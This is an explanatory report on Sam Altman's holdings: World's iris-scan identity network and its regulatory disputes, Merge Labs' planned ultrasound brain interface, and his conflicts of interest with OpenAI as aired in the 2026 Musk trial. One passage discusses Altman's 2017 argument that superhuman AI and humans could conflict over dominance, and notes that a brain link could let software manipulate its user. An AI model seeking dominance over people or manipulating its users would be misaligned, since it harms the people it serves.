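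World appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that splitting the iris codes makes them anonymous, so the right to deletion does not apply. It also has a practical reason to resist, because people who erased every trace of their iris could sign up again, and World could no longer prove that each user is unique. Its business in Europe depends on whether a fragment of an iris code is still personal data, which is a hard legal question.

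The technical changes do much less to address the complaint about payments. World told the Philippine commission that it deletes biometric data within seconds, and the commission replied that such safeguards did not make the collection lawful. Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Outsiders can inspect the code, but they can't check what a contractor told a student in Nairobi. The free tokens, meant as a first step towards a basic income, have become one of World's biggest legal problems.

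### World in late 2026

By July 2026 Orbs had verified more than 18 million people, and 39 million had joined the network in some form, according to Eightco (2026), a company that invests in the token. Eightco (2025) put the verified total at 16.9 million in September 2025. At that rate of growth, World would need centuries to reach its original goal of a billion. Only about 1.1 million users were in North America in spring 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

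In June 2026, Tools for Humanity laid off some of its more than 500 employees, after its heads of security and legal affairs had left, according to a Business Insider report relayed by InternetUA (2026). In July, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling tokens that buyers can't immediately resell, as Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*.

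World now relies on other companies to bring in users. Tinder lets verified people show a badge, and DocuSign has tested the ID for signatures. On Zoom, a badge shows that a caller is human and not a deepfake. World made the Zoom feature generally available in October 2026 and launched a version of its ID for banks the same day. It named Bain Capital and the fund manager VanEck among its "design partners" but no bank that was using the product (Abrams, 2026, *World launches World ID suite for banks*). Bain Capital is not a neutral customer, since its crypto arm took part in July's token sale.

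For these checks, World accepts an Orb scan, a selfie or a government document, and each company decides which one it needs. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that only an Orb scan earns the "Proof of Human", the credential for being a unique person. A selfie is more convenient, but it doesn't provide this proof, which made World different from other identity services.

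The newest use is for AI agents, programs that shop, book and browse for their owners. In March 2026 World launched AgentKit, which lets verified people lend their proof to an agent (Snow 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). A website can then accept the agent because a person is behind it (Unchained, *World expands AgentKit*). It can also set limits per person, so if a shop allows two tickets each, someone with a thousand agents still gets two. This is a sensible use of proof of personhood, and perhaps a better one than keeping bots out, because many bots will be working for real customers. Puppeteers are still a problem, since someone who controls a hundred other people's IDs can get 200 tickets.

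### Merge Labs and the idea of a merge

While World tries to keep people distinguishable from machines, Altman's other venture with Blania, Merge Labs, aims to connect the two. The idea goes back to Altman's 2017 essay *The Merge*, in which he argued that people will build superhuman AI unless they destroy themselves first, and that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. He therefore called joining with the machines "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he wrote, humans may turn out to be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a bigger one and is then no longer needed.

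Altman used the word "merge" loosely. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones control what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and that it could end with electrodes in the brain or with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The Nation (2026) contrasts the essay with his May 2026 statement that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. The tone does differ, but the essay also treats replacement as the outcome to avoid.

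Merge Labs came out of semi-secrecy in January 2026. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* lists six co-founders. Altman, Blania and Sandro Herbig, who also works on World, are on the business side. The scientists are Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, who founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that uses ultrasound to study the brain.

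Merge Labs raised a seed round of $252 million from investors including OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) also lists Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. Altman is not on the published lists of investors, but those lists are incomplete, so he may have invested. They also don't show how much of the company he owns as a co-founder.

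### Ultrasound instead of electrodes

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, sends signals to it, or does both. The best-known devices use electrodes, fine wires that surgeons or robots place next to neurons, the cells that carry the brain's signals. An electrode picks up a neuron's electrical pulses directly, so the signal is fast and precise. But electrodes reach only a few millimetres into the brain and detect only nearby neurons. They can also damage tissue, and scars then weaken the signal over time.

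Merge Labs wants to use ultrasound, sound too high-pitched to hear, which can travel many centimetres through the brain. Norman says it can pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of human cortex that wide holds a few dozen neurons, so ultrasound would measure the activity of small groups of cells, while a good electrode can record from a single one. Ultrasound also can't detect electrical pulses. Existing ultrasound systems mostly measure changes in blood flow, which follow a burst of activity by a second or more.

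The company's solution is to give neurons special proteins that would change with the cell's activity in a way ultrasound can detect. Shapiro's laboratory has developed proteins of this kind, as a counterpart to the glowing proteins neuroscientists use in animals. Merge Labs has not said how it would get the proteins into a human brain. Core Memory expects it to use gene therapy, but notes that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

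Making the method non-invasive is a goal for later, although people often describe it that way already. The first device might sit on the dura, the membrane around the brain, which would require a surgeon to open the skull. An external device would come later, if at all. Even then, users would need gene therapy to put proteins in their brain cells, which many healthy people would consider a bigger step than wearing a headset.

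Merge Labs has published no results from a device of its own. Forest Neurotech has shown that ultrasound can see much deeper into patients' brains than electrodes can, and Shapiro's proteins exist in the laboratory, but nobody has combined the two in a person. Blania says the work "will probably take many years". Electrodes are far ahead in practice. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor by thought, according to Vance's magazine article *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a man with ALS, a disease that causes paralysis, used an implant at home for two years and now works full time.

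### Would a link help people keep up with AI?

Blania told Core Memory that such a device is "equally important as AGI itself", because people will need it to understand and use very capable AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* argues more mildly that computing advances whenever people get a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI".

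A faster connection speeds up only the communication part of the work. Suppose someone spends 30% of the day telling an AI what to do and reading its answers, and the rest thinking and deciding. If the link made all communication instant, the same work would take 70% of the time, so the person would be about 1.4 times as fast. AI systems can already be many times faster than people at some tasks, and they keep improving, so the time a person takes to think soon becomes the limit.

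*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) offers a more ambitious picture. Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a startup that wants to turn thoughts into text using sensors outside the head, and so has a stake in the idea. In a scene the essay imagines in 2027, a researcher glances at a chart and feels confused by its labels, and an AI agent fixes them without being asked. This would save the researcher the effort of putting half-formed thoughts into words, a saving the calculation above leaves out. But the agent in this scene has already been working alone for more than a day, so the researcher is still not keeping pace with it, even with a better way to supervise it.

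To keep up in understanding, people would also need information to flow from the machine into the brain. Shapiro says ultrasound could change brain activity as well as read it. But changing the activity of a brain region falls far short of conveying an idea, and implants so far have mostly succeeded at getting signals out of the brain.

Altman's argument about conflict has a different weakness, because a merge removes the conflict only if the machines have some reason to stay joined to people. Hudson (2017) objected in *We're not in the Merge* that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". A company or an army could also gain speed by running its AI without waiting for human brains. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. That may be true, and would be a reason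 to want a merge, but it doesn't show that one would work.

A link that can write to the brain would also let software influence its user more directly than it can through a screen. Altman was already complaining in 2017 that he had "a very hard time resisting what the algorithms want me to do".

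## Conflicts between these holdings and OpenAI

Merge Labs is one of several companies linked to Altman that have made deals with OpenAI. When Altman owns part of the other company, the deal is a related-party transaction, meaning one between a company and either a person who helps run it or a business in which that person has a stake. Such deals are legal and fairly common, but they give the person a chance to use one company's money to benefit the other. Companies usually guard against this through recusal, in which the person steps aside and the other directors decide.

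Altman is accused of using his position at OpenAI to raise the value of his own investments. Most of the public evidence comes from a trial in May 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI and Altman over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit business. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies Altman had invested in that had also done business with OpenAI. His stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Helion accounted for about $1.65 billion of that, Stripe for $633 million, and Retro Biosciences, which works on drugs against ageing, for $258 million. The others were the chip maker Cerebras, the device maker Humane, the software companies Lattice and Software Applications, the drug developer Formation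 Bio, and Reddit, whose shares Altman had already sold.

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI, which paid him $66,000 in 2024, according to *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), Business Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. Boards of listed companies usually restrict a chief executive's outside holdings and pay them partly in shares, so that they gain when the company does. Altman's incentives are close to the reverse. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million, his stake of just under a third would gain about $31 million, and he would have no direct OpenAI shares to lose value. He has other reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, including his job and his reputation.

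### Helion

Helion accounts for about two thirds of the value on Molo's list, so the charge depends mostly on Altman's dealings with the company. He testified that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He was then Helion's chairman and one of its largest investors.

In 2024 OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement on future power. Altman said he recused himself on both sides and did not sign it. GeekWire reported from the trial that he also testified that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion, and that the agreement gave it "the opportunity to do that in the future". Helion had no electricity to sell, so OpenAI seems to have risked little.

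The Journal reported that Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was completing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. An investor negotiating with Altman over OpenAI has a reason to keep him happy, regardless of its views on fusion. Recusal at OpenAI does not protect against this, because OpenAI was not a party to the Helion deal and its directors had nothing to vote on.

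Altman then proposed that OpenAI itself put about $500 million into Helion, as half of a $1 billion funding round. Helion was behind on its technical promises and running low on cash. The deal would have valued it at about $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some avoided the internal chat channel set up to discuss the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court. OpenAI declined to invest.

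The table scales Altman's $1.65 billion stake to each valuation. It does not account for dilution, which shrinks existing owners' percentages when a company issues new shares.

| Helion's valuation | Source of the valuation | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion | January 2025 funding round | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion | June 2026 funding round | about $4.7 billion |
| $35 billion | Proposal that OpenAI refused | about $10.7 billion |

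OpenAI would therefore have spent $500 million, and Altman's stake would have gained about $9 billion on paper. He could not have sold it at that valuation. The $500 million would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, and the price one friendly buyer pays for 1.4% of a company is weak evidence of what others would pay for a third of it. The Journal reported, however, that Altman has pledged startup shares as security for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he uses to make more investments. A higher valuation could let him borrow more if Helion shares are among those he pledged.

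OpenAI made a second power agreement with Helion. Altman testified that he knew of an agreement from March 2026 but not its details. It appears to be the contract the Journal described, which gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035. To supply the full amount, Helion would need a thousand 50-megawatt plants, the minimum size of the plant it has promised Microsoft.

A right to buy power costs OpenAI little if the power never arrives, so a board can easily approve it. The contract can be worth much more to Helion, which has cited it in talks with investors. In June 2026 Helion raised money at nearly three times its previous valuation. Business Today had reported that Thrive Capital, a firm with close ties to Altman, was expected to lead the round. Some of the increase may have come from Helion's fusion results that February, and no public evidence separates their effect from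 the contract's. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile article that relays American press reports, puts Altman's stake after the round at $4.1 billion or more, somewhat below the simple estimate in the table.

Microsoft's contract with Helion offers Altman some support, because it suggests that a large electricity buyer that he does not run can want an agreement with Helion. But Microsoft is not a fully independent example, since it is one of OpenAI's largest investors and has worked closely with Altman for years.

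### Reddit, Cerebras and the other companies

Altman took a more direct part in the Reddit deal. In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for access to Reddit's content, in a deal GeekWire puts at $200 million. Altman's Reddit shares were worth more than $600 million the day the company went public earlier that year. Molo told him he had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal grew out of mediation under the threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. He said other people were in the room and the board was to approve any final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

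If Altman's account is right, OpenAI's board agreed to the arrangement in advance, and he did not deceive it. But he negotiated on OpenAI's behalf with a company in which he had a large stake, and an ordinary recusal would have kept him out of those talks.

OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of computing from Cerebras, in which Altman holds a stake that Reuters puts at $3.2 million. Wallstreetcn reports that the stake had grown more than sixfold by June 2026, which would make it worth about $20 million, still a small fraction of his stake in Helion. In 2019 OpenAI also agreed to spend $51 million on chips from another startup that Altman had reportedly backed, according to a WIRED report relayed by Gizmodo.

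In the summer of 2025, Altman approached the rocket maker Stoke Space and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake, partly to build data centres in space. He had a financial interest in Stoke through Hydrazine, which had become his family office. In February 2026 he publicly called the idea of data centres in space "ridiculous", which surprised some of the people involved in the negotiations. Stoke never became a partner of OpenAI, and after the Journal asked about the talks, people close to OpenAI said the talks were no longer active.

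Merge Labs is different because Altman sits on its board but holds no equity, according to Business Today, so he doesn't profit directly when OpenAI invests in it. But he has a duty to both companies, and their interests may differ over the price of shares or the ownership of joint research.

Molo's list did not include Oklo or Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which suggests that neither had done business with OpenAI by then. Oklo may do so later, since Altman left its board partly to let it pursue deals with AI companies. He is still chairman of Tools for Humanity, and OpenAI would face the same questions about conflicts of interest if it adopted World's ID for its users.

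Altman also answered questions about OpenAI's startup fund, which he legally controlled for a time as its general partner. He testified that he never received any money from it. He said he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and appointing an executive with equity would have caused tax problems.

### What Altman's recusal left out

Altman's general defence is that he recuses himself from related-party transactions and leaves them to the boards of the companies involved (Lopatto and Field, 2026). When Molo asked during the trial what recusal meant in practice for Helion, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms".

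Those steps come at the end of a deal, after somebody has suggested a partner, persuaded colleagues that it is worth pursuing, compared it with the alternatives and negotiated a price. Altman's version of recusal lets him do all of this and then step out before the vote. He suggested Helion to the board and vouched for it, and later proposed the $500 million investment. He also took part in the negotiations with Reddit and approached Stoke himself.

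The board can still refuse Altman's proposals, as OpenAI did when he asked it to invest in Helion. This is the best evidence that his influence has limits. But the directors can refuse only the proposals that reach them, and by refusing one they don't learn which other energy suppliers he might have suggested if he had no stake in Helion.

Altman also acknowledged that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power, work he did while he was chairman of Helion. The conflict was therefore part of his daily job, because almost any choice about how OpenAI gets its electricity affects how much it might want from Helion. He left Helion's board in March 2026 but kept his shares.

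The employees who assess such deals ultimately report to Altman, which makes frank criticism harder even when he is absent. If Altman handed one of these decisions to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, it would go to someone with some of the same interests. Lopatto (2026) noted during Brockman's testimony that his financial disclosures list Helion, Cerebras and Stripe. Brockman also owns part of Altman's family fund.

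A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman "recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI" and left the board so that the companies could explore partnerships. The statement matches his testimony but does not address his role in proposing the deals.

In his defence, Altman also told the court that OpenAI's nonprofit now holds a stake in the company worth more than $200 billion, and that nothing else he could have done would have raised so much for a charity, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. That is a serious answer to Musk's claim that Altman robbed the charity. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI got fair terms from Helion or Reddit, since a company can become enormously valuable and still make some deals that favour its chief executive.

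On this evidence, Altman had real conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's way of handling them was too narrow. The evidence does not show that OpenAI overpaid any of his companies. Testing that would require the contract terms, the competing offers, and what the directors knew when they approved each deal.

### The 2023 dismissal and OpenAI's conflict rules

OpenAI's directors were already worried about Altman's investments when they dismissed him in November 2023. In their public statement, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The Journal later reported that some of the directors who voted to remove him knew too little about his startup holdings to tell how he might gain from the deals he was pursuing for OpenAI. Directors can't ask someone to recuse himself over a stake they don't know about.

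Altman's investments were one of several concerns. At the 2026 trial, former directors blamed a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that the board would not explain its statement to him at the time, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" between them.

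After Altman returned, a new board said it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. It did not publish the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy requires Altman to disclose all his holdings or stops him from proposing deals with his own companies, or whether the committee asks for an independent valuation. His testimony suggests he believes the policy lets him propose such deals.

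Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, told the Journal in 2026 that he sees every day why Altman is "so uniquely qualified to be leading this company". His statement doesn't cover how the board handles the conflicts. Molo also questioned how independent the board is. In court, he showed messages from the weekend after Altman's dismissal in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should join a new board. Altman replied that he needed reassurance before he would come back, and that the old directors had appointed the new ones.

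### The official inquiries and the Musk verdict

In a letter to Altman on May 8, 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) said it was investigating whether money from nonprofits had artificially raised the value of companies in which the nonprofits' executives had invested. It asked for a briefing on the audit committee and for every conflict-of-interest policy OpenAI had used since 2015, all by May 22. The letter relies on newspaper reports and trial evidence, and it makes no finding against Altman.

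Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, to examine OpenAI closely before it went public. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, a press release from the West Virginia Attorney General's Office. They were worried about state employees' pensions. Index funds and other pooled investments will include OpenAI's shares once it is listed, so pension funds would be "forced buyers", as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported. The SEC declined to comment.

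Musk had asked for about $150 billion in damages and for Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership. On May 18, a nine-person jury deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors ruled only on timing and did not decide the allegations themselves.

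The verdict therefore neither clears Altman of self-dealing nor supports the charge. A ruling on the merits might not have settled it either, because Musk's main complaint was that OpenAI had betrayed its founding as a charity, and his lawyers raised the outside investments largely to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought his chances were poor because the rule on deadlines is usually clear. "What the jury found is that he took too long," Ghosh said in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. The appeal would probably be about the deadline, so even if Musk won, another court would still have to hear the substance of the case.

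OpenAI's share sale is more likely to bring out new facts. The company filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, which lets the SEC review it before investors see it. The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of up to $1 trillion and could list as early as September. The draft was still confidential on June 24, when the news site The Information published some of its figures. According to Wallstreetcn's summary, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter went to related parties. That figure does not measure OpenAI's dealings with Altman's companies, because accountants also count large investors as related parties, and much of the money went to Microsoft for computing.

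The public version of a US prospectus must list deals from roughly the past three years that are worth more than $120,000 and in which an executive has a material interest. It must also describe the company's policy for reviewing such deals. For OpenAI, that period would include the Reddit deal and both Helion agreements, and the company would have to describe the rules its board has kept private since Altman's return.
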